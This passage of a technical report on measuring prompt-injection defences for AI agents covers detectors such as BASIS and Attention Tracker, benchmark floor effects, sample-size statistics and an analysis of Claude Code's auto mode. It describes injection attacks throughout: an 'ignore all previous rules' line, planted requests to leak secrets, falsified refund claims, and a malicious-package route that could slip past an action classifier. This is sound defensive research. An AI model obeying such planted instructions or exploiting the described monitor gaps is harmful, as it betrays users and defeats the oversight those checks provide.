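ρ = I / (I + D)

A value near 1 means the head draws mostly on the instructions. One linear classifier uses these ratios to estimate whether an injection is present, and another estimates whether the model will follow it. BASIS rejects the text only if both estimates exceed their thresholds.

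To train the second classifier, which predicts whether an injection will work, Qin and colleagues ran the model on about 1,500 attacks for each task and recorded which ones it followed. On Qwen3-8B, the first classifier, which estimates whether an injection is present, typically used about ten attention heads, and the second used 100 to 300. Among attacks, the first classifier's estimate was a poor predictor of which would work, with an AUROC of 0.707, while the second classifier averaged 0.953.

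The following results are for Qwen3-8B classifying the sentiment of texts under the first wording of its prompt. The model resisted 322 of the 500 attacks and followed 178:

| Scanner | All attacks flagged | Resisted attacks flagged (FPR-S) | Working attacks flagged (*s*) | Residual attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| ProtectAI | 92.4% | 88.8% | 98.9% | 0.4% |
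| Language model as judge | 91.0% | 94.1% | 85.4% | 5.2% |
| BASIS | 42.0% | 12.4% | 95.5% | 1.6% |

ProtectAI and the judge have nearly the same detection rate, but ProtectAI missed two working attacks and the judge missed 26. ProtectAI flagged working attacks more often than attacks the model resisted, while the judge did the opposite.

BASIS flagged fewer than half of the attacks, yet it let through fewer working attacks than the judge did. PromptGuard has the lowest residual attack success in the table, but it flagged 92.2% of clean texts in this task. The model resisted every attack under the strongest prompt wording, and BASIS rejected none of those attacks.

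BASIS did less well on some harder tasks. When the larger Qwen3-32B translated text under the strongest wording, 190 of 500 attacks worked. BASIS stopped about 74% of those, so 10.0% of the 500 still worked, and it also rejected 38.4% of the attacks that the model resisted. Translation may be difficult because the model has to reproduce the planted instruction in another language without obeying it.

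Every attack in these tests tried to make the model output a fixed phrase, such as "haha pwned!". This makes success easy to check, but the attacks are much simpler than those on an agent. Qin and colleagues also trained and tested the classifiers for each task on the same kinds of attack. Someone using BASIS with a coding agent would need access to the model's attention and a large set of attack runs to train on.

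### Is a flag on a resisted attack an error?

The name FPR-S implies that flagging a resisted attack is a false positive. Qin and colleagues argue that it amounts to over-refusal, because the user loses a task the model would have completed safely. In the results above, the model resisted most of the attacks.

Shire and Kim take the opposite position in PIDS-Bench, where an attack succeeds if the scanner classifies it as harmless, whatever the model does next. They leave the model out so that missed attacks and false alarms depend only on the scanner. Under this definition, flagging an attack that the model resists is correct. Dong and colleagues similarly label a turn as positive if the latest tool result contains an injection, whether or not the agent obeys it.

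One argument for counting the flag as correct is that an agent's resistance can change while the text stays the same. If a developer edits the prompt or replaces the model, an attack that used to fail may succeed. A label that records whether the text contains an injection is still valid after such a change, but whether the attack succeeds has to be tested again. The flag can also lead someone to remove the planted text before another agent reads it.

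Blocking also has a downside even when the attack is real. With the resistant model in the worked example, the scanner blocks 692 attacks that would have failed and eight that would have worked, or about 87 failed attacks for each successful one. With the susceptible model, the ratio is only 1.5 to one. Blocking 87 issues or web pages to stop one successful attack may be worthwhile if the agent could leak production credentials, but probably not if the worst outcome is a bad summary.

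Much of the disagreement goes away once the tester specifies what the flag will do. If it alerts a person to hostile text, the right standard is whether an injection is present. If it blocks the agent's work, the tester also needs to know whether the model would have obeyed. A system could do both by reporting every likely injection and blocking only those that seem likely to work. BASIS already produces the two estimates this would require.

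FPR-S probably overstates how much legitimate work a scanner blocks. Qin and colleagues describe resisted attacks as inputs on which the model would still complete the original task correctly, but their labels record only whether it followed the injected instruction. Hermon and colleagues' work on fidelity showed that a model can resist an injection and still drop part of the text it was supposed to process. A tester could measure the lost work directly by running the model without the scanner and counting how many resisted attacks end in a correctly completed task.

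Until the field agrees on a definition, the most useful results include separate detection rates for attacks that succeeded and attacks the model resisted, along with the false-alarm rate on clean text. Readers can then apply either definition, which they can't do with only a single detection rate or F1 score.

### Five ways of reading a model's internal state

In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey compared five methods of detecting injections from a model's internal state and reported results separately for successful and unsuccessful attacks. They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Every prompt put a trusted task before external content, so the methods could not use the layout to tell attacks from harmless texts.

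GPT-5.6 Luna judged each response twice, with different instructions each time, and a further review settled disagreements and uncertain cases. An attack counted as successful only if the model visibly did what the attacker wanted. 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. Gupta and Tembey fixed all the detection scores before matching them to these outcomes, so the outcomes could not influence the choice of layers or attention heads.

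The methods differ in what they measure and what they learned from:

- PIShield's classifier learned from 680 pairs of clean and injected prompts, so it recognises the presence of an injection.
- Attention Tracker uses 19 attention heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma. Its score is one minus the average share of attention that goes to the trusted task.
- The role probe learned to recognise system messages from identical documents presented under different roles, so it can't rely on their subject or wording.
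- The exposure probe reads the state just before the model begins its answer.
- For the Jacobian lens, a classifier looks for words such as "injection", "fake" and "fraud". It also uses the first 20 tokens of the answer, so this version can't block an attack before the model starts responding.

The table gives the AUROC for each group of attacks against the same 1,000 harmless texts:

| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
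|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was best at separating successful attacks from harmless text on both models, and PIShield was best at separating unsuccessful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that some methods detect that the model has recognised an attack, while others detect the attack's influence on its answer. An instruction to ignore all previous rules is easy to recognise and reject, so it may produce a strong signal in PIShield without causing harm. A model that obeys an instruction has to draw on the text containing it, which is closer to what Attention Tracker measures.

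When Gupta and Tembey combined all the attacks on Qwen, Attention Tracker's AUROC was 0.794 and PIShield's was 0.793. The scores are this close only because 40% of the attacks succeeded. If each method kept the same AUROC on successful attacks and on failed ones, but only 2% of attacks succeeded, PIShield's combined score would rise to about 0.89 and Attention Tracker's would fall to about 0.70. A benchmark run on a resistant model could therefore rank PIShield higher even though Attention Tracker is better at detecting the few attacks that work.

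The successful and failed attacks differ in more than their outcomes. To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey strengthened some failed attacks by adding a sentence that presented the planted instruction as the controlling request. They included only the versions that then worked. These make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, or 41%, so a method could score well there partly by reacting to the added sentence. On Qwen they make up only 53 of the 800, and the same three methods still did better on successful attacks. The added sentence therefore probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, though other differences in wording, length or source might.

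The results also depend on the test. Attention Tracker had an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models in Qin and colleagues' tests, which used a small set of blunt attack templates. The exposure probe scored between 0.934 and 0.979 in Dong and colleagues' original experiments, but 0.836 on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma in Gupta and Tembey's tests. Gupta and Tembey trained the probe on AgentDojo runs and applied it to prompts in a different format, so the lower scores may reflect the change of format more than the method.

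These AUROC figures can't go straight into the formula for a scanner's contribution, which requires *s*, the share of successful attacks flagged at a particular threshold. Gupta and Tembey did not set thresholds, but they have a score and an outcome for every attack, so they could calculate *s* at a 1% false-alarm rate. Only the ten highest-scoring of the 1,000 harmless texts would determine that threshold, so a precise answer would require more harmless texts.

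## When attacks fail even without a scanner

A tester can find out which working attacks a scanner flags only if some attacks work, and on a resistant model there may be none. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) paired each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office with a randomly chosen attack and ran them on GPT-5.6 Luna. All 40 attacks failed, both with no defence and with every defence the team tried, so the test could not distinguish a good defence from a useless one.

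### Forty old attacks and forty new ones

Chang and colleagues added four defences to Luna:

- CaMeL uses one model to plan the task and keeps untrusted data away from it in a second model. It also checks tool calls against security policies.
- MELON runs the agent again with the user's task masked. If the agent still takes the same actions, the instruction probably came from the data.
- A small DeBERTa classifier scores the text for signs of an injection.
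- PromptArmor uses a language model to find injected instructions and delete them before the agent reads the text.

They also tested Meta SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections, in place of Luna.

GPT-5.6 Terra then turned each of the 40 cases into a new one. The new attacks take effect only under a stated condition, concern the same subject as the user's task, and change what the agent writes or passes to its tools but not which tools it uses. For example, one such attack would make the agent report an invoice total of $50 instead of $500 only if the user asks about the invoice. The team kept every new case that had these properties, whether or not the attack worked.

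| Defence | Original attacks that worked | New attacks that worked | 95% Wilson interval, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 40 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 9% to 32% |
| MELON | 0 of 40 | 8 of 40 (20%) | 10% to 35% |
| DeBERTa | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 3% to 20% |
| PromptArmor | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 3% to 20% |
| CaMeL | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 0% to 13% |

SecAlign had the same 17.5% as Luna without a defence.

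These numbers are too small to rank the defences by security. McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two systems on the same items, according to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020). It ignores the items on which both systems had the same outcome and checks whether the rest favour one system more than chance would explain. In the best case for PromptArmor, the three attacks that succeeded against it were among the seven that worked without a defence. Four attacks then changed from success to failure, and none changed the other way. Four coin tosses all land on the same side 12.5% of the time, so this is weak evidence that PromptArmor did anything. The same is true of DeBERTa. For CaMeL, the p-value is 0.03 if the one attack that succeeded against it was among the seven and 0.07 if not, before correcting for testing four defences.

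The defenses differ much more clearly in utility. With PromptArmor, the agent completed 90% of the user's tasks under attack, compared with 40% with DeBERTa, so PromptArmor is a better choice than DeBERTa even though their security results are identical. With CaMeL, the agent completed only 27.5%, and some attacks may have failed because it did so little.

The one extra successful attack with MELON is noise. MELON didn't help because the condition in the planted text may no longer hold once MELON masks the user's task. The instruction then has no effect in the second run, and MELON has nothing to detect.

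Chang and colleagues attribute the failure of all 40 original attacks to their use of a recent model. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, also resisted all 40. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against the same model 43% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of user task. *AutoDojo* used banking, Slack and travel tasks instead of office tasks, but the wording of the attacks probably mattered too. AgentDojo's standard attack presents the instruction as an important message to the model, while the original attacks that Chang and colleagues print are bare requests.

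The team also chose Luna partly because it had resisted all the original attacks. That choice makes the contrast between the old and new cases look somewhat larger than it would with a model chosen for other reasons.

### How many attacks a low baseline requires

Ma and colleagues describe the same floor effect with Claude Haiku 4.5. Without a defence, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time (about one time in 389), so every defence they added got a near-perfect score. The defences still had their usual drawbacks. DRIFT, which checks the agent's actions against a plan and removes suspicious instructions from tool outputs, left attack success at 0.3% but reduced the share of clean tasks completed from 70.2% to 45.6%.

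A larger test can detect smaller effects, but the required size grows quickly as the baseline falls. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for comparing two systems. If attack success is *p₁* without the scanner and *p₂* with it, and each arm of the test uses its own independent set of attacks, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

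The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. When attacks rarely succeed, the top of the fraction shrinks in proportion to the success rate but the bottom shrinks with its square. Showing that a scanner halves a 1% success rate therefore takes about 60 times as many attacks as showing that it halves a 40% rate:

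| Attack success without and with the scanner | Attacks per arm, separate sets | Attacks needed, same set in both arms, best case |
|---|---|---|
| 40% → 20% | 80 | 32 |
| 10% → 5% | 430 | 150 |
| 1% → 0.5% | 4,700 | 1,560 |
| 0.2% → 0.1% | 23,500 | 7,840 |

The last row starts from the single-attempt success rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5. AgentDojo has just over 900 combinations of user task and attack, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which is too few for either of the last two rows.

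Running the same attacks in both arms saves so much because neither arm can get more of the easy attacks by luck. The last column assumes that the scanner sometimes turns a success into a failure but never the reverse. If it lowers attack success by δ, the formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − δ) / δ

A simpler but rougher rule is that McNemar's test needs about 8/δ attacks, which gives 40 for the first row and 1,600 for the third. This is because the test can't reach significance at the 5% level with fewer than six changed attacks, and a tester has about an 80% chance of seeing at least six if the expected number is eight. The formula's 32 for the first row is slightly too low because its approximation is poor for small samples.

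The saving is usually smaller in practice, because an agent can resist an attack in one run and follow it in the next even if the scanner does nothing. Kotawala compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that using the same questions for both models reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. Repeating each test item several times reduces the noise from this variation between runs, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a version of the calculation for such tests. If the scanner is one that blocks, running it in log-only mode, where it records detections without blocking, saves even more.

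When no attacks succeed without a scanner, the result still limits how much a scanner could help, because it can't prevent more attacks than would have succeeded. With no successes in 40 attempts, the Wilson interval for the baseline extends to 9%, so a scanner might still prevent up to nine attacks in 100. With no successes in 1,000 attempts, the upper limit falls to about 0.4%. That may be low enough for a team to decide that a scanner isn't worth its false alarms, provided the tested attacks resemble the ones the team expects.

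### Attacks that alter the user's task

When attacks rarely succeed even without a scanner, one option is to test with attacks that are harder for models to recognise. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the attacker tries to change the outcome of the user's task instead of starting a different one. In one case, a user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence contains false claims meant to raise the refund to $1,074.99. The agent would issue a refund anyway, so a successful attack changes only the amount.

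The Amazon team counts a false claim as an injection only if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. If the user had asked only what reason the buyer gave, a lie from the buyer would be misinformation rather than an injection, since the buyer is the proper source for that answer. Every user request in the benchmark therefore either settles the targeted decision or names the record or procedure that settles it.

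The benchmark has 90 cases in office work, software maintenance and marketplace disputes. Each case has up to 19 versions of the attack, and the team tested every combination of model and defence on all 1,433 versions. The team selected cases for validity, regardless of whether the attacks worked.

Three kinds of defence are relevant here. Spotlighting marks where tool output begins and ends, and Sandwich repeats the user's request after each tool result. Two other prompts tell the agent which sources to trust over others, one in general terms and one tailored to each environment. The only scanner is DRIFT's isolator, tested without the rest of DRIFT. It uses the agent's own model to remove instructions from tool output that conflict with the user's request. The table gives attack success for each model, followed by the average share of clean tasks completed:

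| Defence | DeepSeek V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 20.6% | 17.4% | 12.9% | 11.1% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | 22.1% | 18.6% | 17.5% | 11.8% | 8.1% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | 16.6% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 98.5% |
| General source ranking | 20.7% | 14.1% | 12.9% | 11.1% | 5.3% | 99.6% |
| Tailored source ranking | 17.1% | 9.4% | 7.8% | 7.5% | 2.8% | 99.3% |
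| Isolator | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.2% | 98.0% |

Without a defence, no model's attack success rate is near zero, so the differences between defences are clear. Of the five defences in the table, the isolator had the lowest average attack success rate, at 6.6% compared with 17.0% for no defence. CaMeL, which is not in the table, reduced the rate to 1.3%, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of clean tasks. The tailored prompt probably looks better here than it would elsewhere, because it states the same principles that the team used to build the test cases.

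Testing the same attacks with and without a defence makes small effects easier to detect. With Spotlighting, average attack success was 15.6%, with a 95% interval of 12.0% to 19.4%, and the interval without a defence was 13.3% to 21.1%. These intervals overlap too much to show an effect, but comparing the results case by case gave a reduction of 1.4 points, with an interval of 0.6 to 2.3, so Spotlighting probably does have a small effect.

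The team also varied the kind of false belief that each attack tries to create while keeping the harmful outcome the same. These are averages over the five models:

| What the attack targets | Example in the refund case | No defence | Sandwich | Isolator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's goal | A request to refund $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| The rule to apply | A made-up policy that adds repair costs | 21.2% | 10.9% | 5.4% |
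| Consequences | A warning that a smaller refund will cause a chargeback | 13.7% | 7.9% | 2.7% |
| Available actions | A claim that the system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a record | A claim that the $899.99 leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | A claim that the authorised refund is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 15.8% | 12.1% |

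The isolator works well against direct requests but barely reduces attacks that misrepresent what a record means. In the GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.5 runs where the team checked the isolator's actions, it completely removed 78% to 85% of attacks on the agent's goal but only 26% to 34% of those in the last two rows. A false statement of fact looks much like the data the agent is supposed to read. A benchmark of only commands would therefore overstate the isolator's protection against other attacks.

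All five models were old by the end of 2026. Attack success fell from 20.6% with Sonnet 4 to 11.1% with Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may resist these attacks too. Attacks could then again succeed so rarely without a scanner that a test can't show whether adding one helps.

### Testing on a more susceptible model

Replacing the deployed model with a weaker one gives the tester more successful attacks. On Chang and colleagues' 40 new cases, 18 attacks worked against GPT-4o mini without a defence and five worked with PromptArmor. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.01 or less, however many attacks succeeded both with and without PromptArmor. Forty cases were therefore enough to show PromptArmor's benefit on GPT-4o mini, though not on Luna. A weaker model doesn't always suffice. On Llama 3.3 70B, the number of successful attacks fell from ten to five with DeBERTa, which is inconclusive.

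Such a test shows that the scanner can prevent harm in a working agent, and it can reveal practical faults, such as a tool whose output the scanner never checks. It doesn't show how much harm the scanner would prevent with the deployed model, which may follow different attacks. Suppose a scanner flags 90% of blunt attacks and 20% of subtle ones. If a weak model follows 80 blunt attacks and 20 subtle ones, the scanner flags 76% of the attacks that work. If the deployed model follows one blunt attack and nine subtle ones, the scanner flags 27%.

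The best defence can also differ between models. In the Amazon team's results, the isolator beat Sandwich, which repeats the user's request, by almost nine points on DeepSeek V3.1, the most susceptible model, but the two were about equal on Sonnet 4.5 (5.2% and 4.7%). A team that relied on the DeepSeek results would choose the isolator, even though Sandwich works about as well on Sonnet 4.5.

Changing the agent's model may also change the scanner. PromptArmor and the isolator both ran on the agent's own model in these tests, so the GPT-4o mini result is for PromptArmor with GPT-4o mini as the detector. A fixed classifier such as DeBERTa stays the same when the agent's model changes.

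### Using harder attacks

Harder attacks let testers keep using the deployed model, so any success is direct evidence of a weakness in it. They can also show that a low attack success rate came more from weak attacks or an easy benchmark than from the model's resistance. Attack success against Meta SecAlign was 1.9% on AgentDojo but more than four times as high on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that an existing automated attack succeeded in only 2 of 80 scenarios with Gemini Flash 3.6, but attackers that learn from repeated attempts succeeded about a third of the time against even the most resistant model.

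A tester can also raise the baseline attack success rate by making the user's task riskier, without changing the attack. Ma and colleagues grouped requests by how much they let outside text determine the agent's actions. Without a defence, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o mini 87.5% of the time when the request left the choice of action open, as in "do everything on my to-do list", and 63.9% and 43.3% of the time in the two groups of more precise requests. Results from open-ended requests overstate the danger if most of the team's users give precise instructions.

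Another option is to keep only tasks or attacks that are known to work. *INFUSE* did this when it tested defences, which is why attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence there, compared with only 19.6% on the full benchmark. The guard models Qwen Guard and Llama Guard lowered the 58.2% to about 44%, so they have some effect, but its size may differ elsewhere.

Selecting attacks by their success also biases the test, which can make a useless scanner look excellent. Suppose each of 1,000 attacks works 2% of the time. About 20 will succeed in a first round, mostly by luck. If a tester repeats those 20 with a scanner that never flags anything, probably none will work, and the scanner will seem to have stopped them all. A tester can avoid this by discarding the results used for selection and running the chosen attacks again both with and without the scanner.

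Those fresh runs remove the effect of luck, but the results still depend on the system the attacks were selected to beat. INFUSE took 456 attacks that had worked in one coding tool and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex with the same models. Only 102 (22.4%) worked. Some of the others may have succeeded by luck the first time, but many probably depended on the original tool. Similarly, attacks selected against one model can miss another model's weaknesses, including those its scanner most needs to cover. Chang and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing new cases based on three properties, but these cover only a small part of what an attacker might try.

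### Scoring the scanner alone

A test that leaves out the agent, like Liu's comparison of fifteen scanners, has no floor effect, because every injected text counts whether or not a model would follow it. Such a test can use a large sample and can also measure false alarms, and its results don't go out of date when a new agent model is released.

A detection score counts a missed attack the same whether or not it would have caused harm. In the Amazon team's closer look at GLM-5, the isolator failed to fully remove 79 attacks on the agent's goal, rules, expected consequences or available actions, but GLM-5 followed only three of them. A detection score would count all 79 as failures, although better detection could have prevented at most three successful attacks. By contrast, when attacks of these kinds got past Sonnet 4.5's isolator, the model followed them about as often as it did without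 a defence. For both models, attacks that misrepresented records or facts were also about as effective once they got through as they were without a defence.

A tester could weight the scanner's detection rate for each kind of attack by how often that kind succeeds against the deployed model. But if the model resists nearly every attack, too few succeed to calculate the weights.

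## Claude Code's auto mode and a result of zero successful attacks

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of *auto mode*, a setting in Claude Code that lets software approve the agent's actions in place of the user. With auto mode on, none of 720 planted attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models. But almost none succeeded with auto mode off either, so the test has the same floor effect as Chang and colleagues' 40 original attacks.

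### How auto mode works

By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of these requests, and that people who click "approve" so often stop paying close attention. Some users turn the requests off altogether and let the agent do anything. Auto mode is meant as a compromise between the two. Anthropic released it as a preview on March 24, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and in August made it the default for new sessions on most of its plans.

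Auto mode checks both what the agent reads and what it does. A *probe* scans file contents, web pages and command output before they reach the model. If a text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the model still receives it, but the probe adds a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to what the user asked for.

A separate language model, called a *classifier*, reviews shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools before they run. File reads, searches and edits inside the project skip this review. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action and can still allow it. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, and the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%.

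The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool outputs or the agent's explanations. If a file contains an instruction to post the project's secrets to a web address "for validation", and the agent obeys, the classifier can still block the call without seeing the file, because the user didn't ask the agent to send secrets anywhere. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code involves the user again after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

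### Why a warning blurs the scanner's effect

An attack on an agent in auto mode can fail because the model ignores it without any warning, because the warning makes the model ignore it, or because the classifier blocks the action. A count of failed attacks does not show which of these happened.

The classifier's contribution is the easiest to measure. It can block the attacker's action only after the model has proposed it, so every such block means the model did not resist the attack. A tester can count these blocks in the log, but also has to check that the agent, which continues after a block, didn't reach the attacker's goal another way. Counting flags doesn't measure a text scanner's contribution, because text scanners also flag many attacks that the model would have ignored.

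The probe's contribution is harder to measure. By the earlier formula for scanners that warn, where *s* is the share of working attacks flagged and *w* the share of those that succeed anyway, it lowers the attack success rate *A* by

As(1 − w)

Comparing runs with and without the probe gives only the product s(1 − w). In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports such a comparison for coding agents, with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each. These are the results with the models' extended thinking turned on:

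| Model | Attempts that worked, no safeguards | Attempts that worked, with probes | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards → with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 → 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 → 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 → 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 → 5 |

For Opus 5, the probes prevented about 68% of the working attacks. If they added warnings, as they do in Claude Code, they may have flagged about 68% of those attacks, and the model resisted every one that was flagged. Or they may have flagged all of them, and the model obeyed about a third anyway. The first case calls for a better probe, and the second for a better warning or a model that responds to warnings more reliably. A log-only run would distinguish the two cases by measuring *s* directly.

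The probes barely helped Mythos 5. Successful attacks fell from about 36 to 33 in 8,000 attempts, a difference that could be noise, and all of them came from a few scenarios.

To fully separate the effects of auto mode's two layers, a tester would run the same attacks with neither layer, with the probe alone, with the classifier alone, and with both. The system card has results for coding with neither layer and with the probe alone, and for browser use with neither layer and with both.

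### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic commissioned the August test from Trajectory Labs, a startup that attacks AI companies' products to find weaknesses, according to its job advertisement *AI Red Teamer*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the method. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful only if it led to an action that would have done irreversible harm in real use, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the test, so they were unfamiliar to all the tested models.

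The test covered Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each with and without its automatic reviewer:

| Coding tool and mode | Model | Successful attacks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
| Claude Code, no permission checks | Anthropic's latest models | About 2 of 2,160 | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
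| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

Anthropic published the percentages, and the counts in the last three rows are calculated from them. The percentages also show that each Claude model faced 720 attempts (72 scenarios run ten times), although Anthropic's wording could mean that the three models shared 720. An average of 0.09% is impossible with 720 attempts in total, because a single success would be 0.14%, but it fits two successes in 2,160. Both Codex percentages also correspond to whole numbers of attacks out of 720.

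Auto mode can therefore have prevented at most about two attacks in 2,160. Even that is uncertain, because if auto mode had no effect and two successes fell at random between two equally large sets of runs, both would land in the unprotected set a quarter of the time. The absence of successful attacks is almost entirely due to the models' own resistance. Anthropic advises reading the results as a measurement of the underlying model, because the test used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs and left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions.

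Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports the result of zero successful attacks and both Codex figures but omits the 0.09%. Without that number, a reader would naturally assume that auto mode had stopped a large share of the attacks.

Anthropic also reports no task completion rates for this test. The attacks probably didn't fail because the models did nothing, given how capable they are, but control runs without injections would have ruled that out.

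The browser test in the Opus 5 system card is much better evidence that auto mode works. It has 129 scenarios, again with ten attempts at each, and Anthropic chose them so that the agent always views the attack. The models ran in Claude Cowork, another of the company's agents. With thinking on and no safeguards, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8, 29.7% against Mythos 5 and 3.7% against Opus 5. With auto mode, one attempt in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none against the other two. Hundreds of attacks worked without safeguards, and auto mode prevented practically all of them. The comparison still doesn't show how much the probe and the classifier each contributed.

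### What zero successes can support

If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 720 attempts the bound is 0.42%. (The Wilson interval goes slightly higher, to 0.5%, because it is two-sided.)

But if a model always responds to a given scenario in the same way, nine of its ten runs add no information, and the test amounts to 72 attempts. The bound is then 4.1%, ten times as high.

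Anthropic's other tests show that successful attacks bunch. In a test of agents that operate a graphical interface, Opus 5 with thinking followed about 15 attacks in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If those successes had been independent, they would typically have spread over about nine scenarios. The attacker in that test could reuse whatever had worked, which makes bunching more likely.

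The browser test is a closer match because it also has ten attempts per scenario. Without safeguards, about 48 attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 11 scenarios, an average of about 4.3 of the ten attempts in each vulnerable scenario. At that rate, ten attempts would reveal a vulnerable scenario more than 99% of the time. If the same rate held for the Trajectory Labs scenarios, up to 4.1% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable, and up to about 1.8% of all attempts would succeed. This is only a rough guide, because attacks on a vulnerable scenario might succeed less often with auto mode on.

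The three Claude models together had no successful attacks in 2,160 attempts, but the formula's bound of 0.14% is too optimistic because all three faced the same 72 scenarios. For a team that deploys one of these agents, the share of vulnerable scenarios probably matters more than the share of successful attempts, since an attacker who finds a vulnerable scenario can use it again.

These bounds also assume that the attacks a team will face resemble the 72. The software developer Simon Willison doubted this the day after the results came out, in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). He asked for more independent confirmation and described an attack that auto mode might not stop. A third-party package comes with instructions to download some model files before running the tests, and the download command runs a second, malicious package that steals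 data. This could look like ordinary test setup to a classifier that receives only the user's request and the command.

### What the two Codex results compare

The Codex figures look like the with-and-without comparison that the Claude figures can't provide. Attack success fell from 19.03% to 5.83% with the same model and scenarios. Even if the ten runs of each scenario count as a single attempt, the 13-point fall has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 24 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

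However, the two modes differ in more than the reviewer. OpenAI says Full Access removes the limits on which files and networks Codex can reach. Auto-review mode keeps those sandbox limits, and a second agent decides only on requests to exceed them, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. An attack may have failed because the sandbox stopped it and Codex never asked for an exception. The 13 points therefore reflect the combined effect of the sandbox and the reviewer.

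OpenAI's own test of the reviewer suggests that many attacks either never reached it or got its approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it denied 99.3% of synthetic injections meant to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. It denied 90.2% when other kinds of harm, such as destructive deletions, were included. If all the attacks that worked in Full Access had reached a reviewer with these denial rates, attack success would have fallen to between 0.1% and 1.9%.

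Some browser tool calls may not have gone to the reviewer. Trajectory Labs connected the browser tools through MCP, a common standard for giving agents outside tools, and Codex sends MCP calls to the reviewer only when the tool's labels or the user's settings require approval. Attacks on OpenAI's models succeeded more often in browser tasks. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published, so the 5.83% figure may already have been out of date.

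A tester could isolate the reviewer's effect by keeping the sandbox in both arms and, in one arm, approving every request while still recording the reviewer's real verdicts. A sandbox that allows no exceptions would be the wrong baseline, because adding a reviewer to it could only let more attacks through.

The difference between Codex's 5.83% and Claude Code's zero is even weaker evidence about the reviewers, because the models and coding tools also differ. The Claude models did better with no safeguards than GPT-5.6 Sol did with its reviewer.

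### Miss rates for other threats

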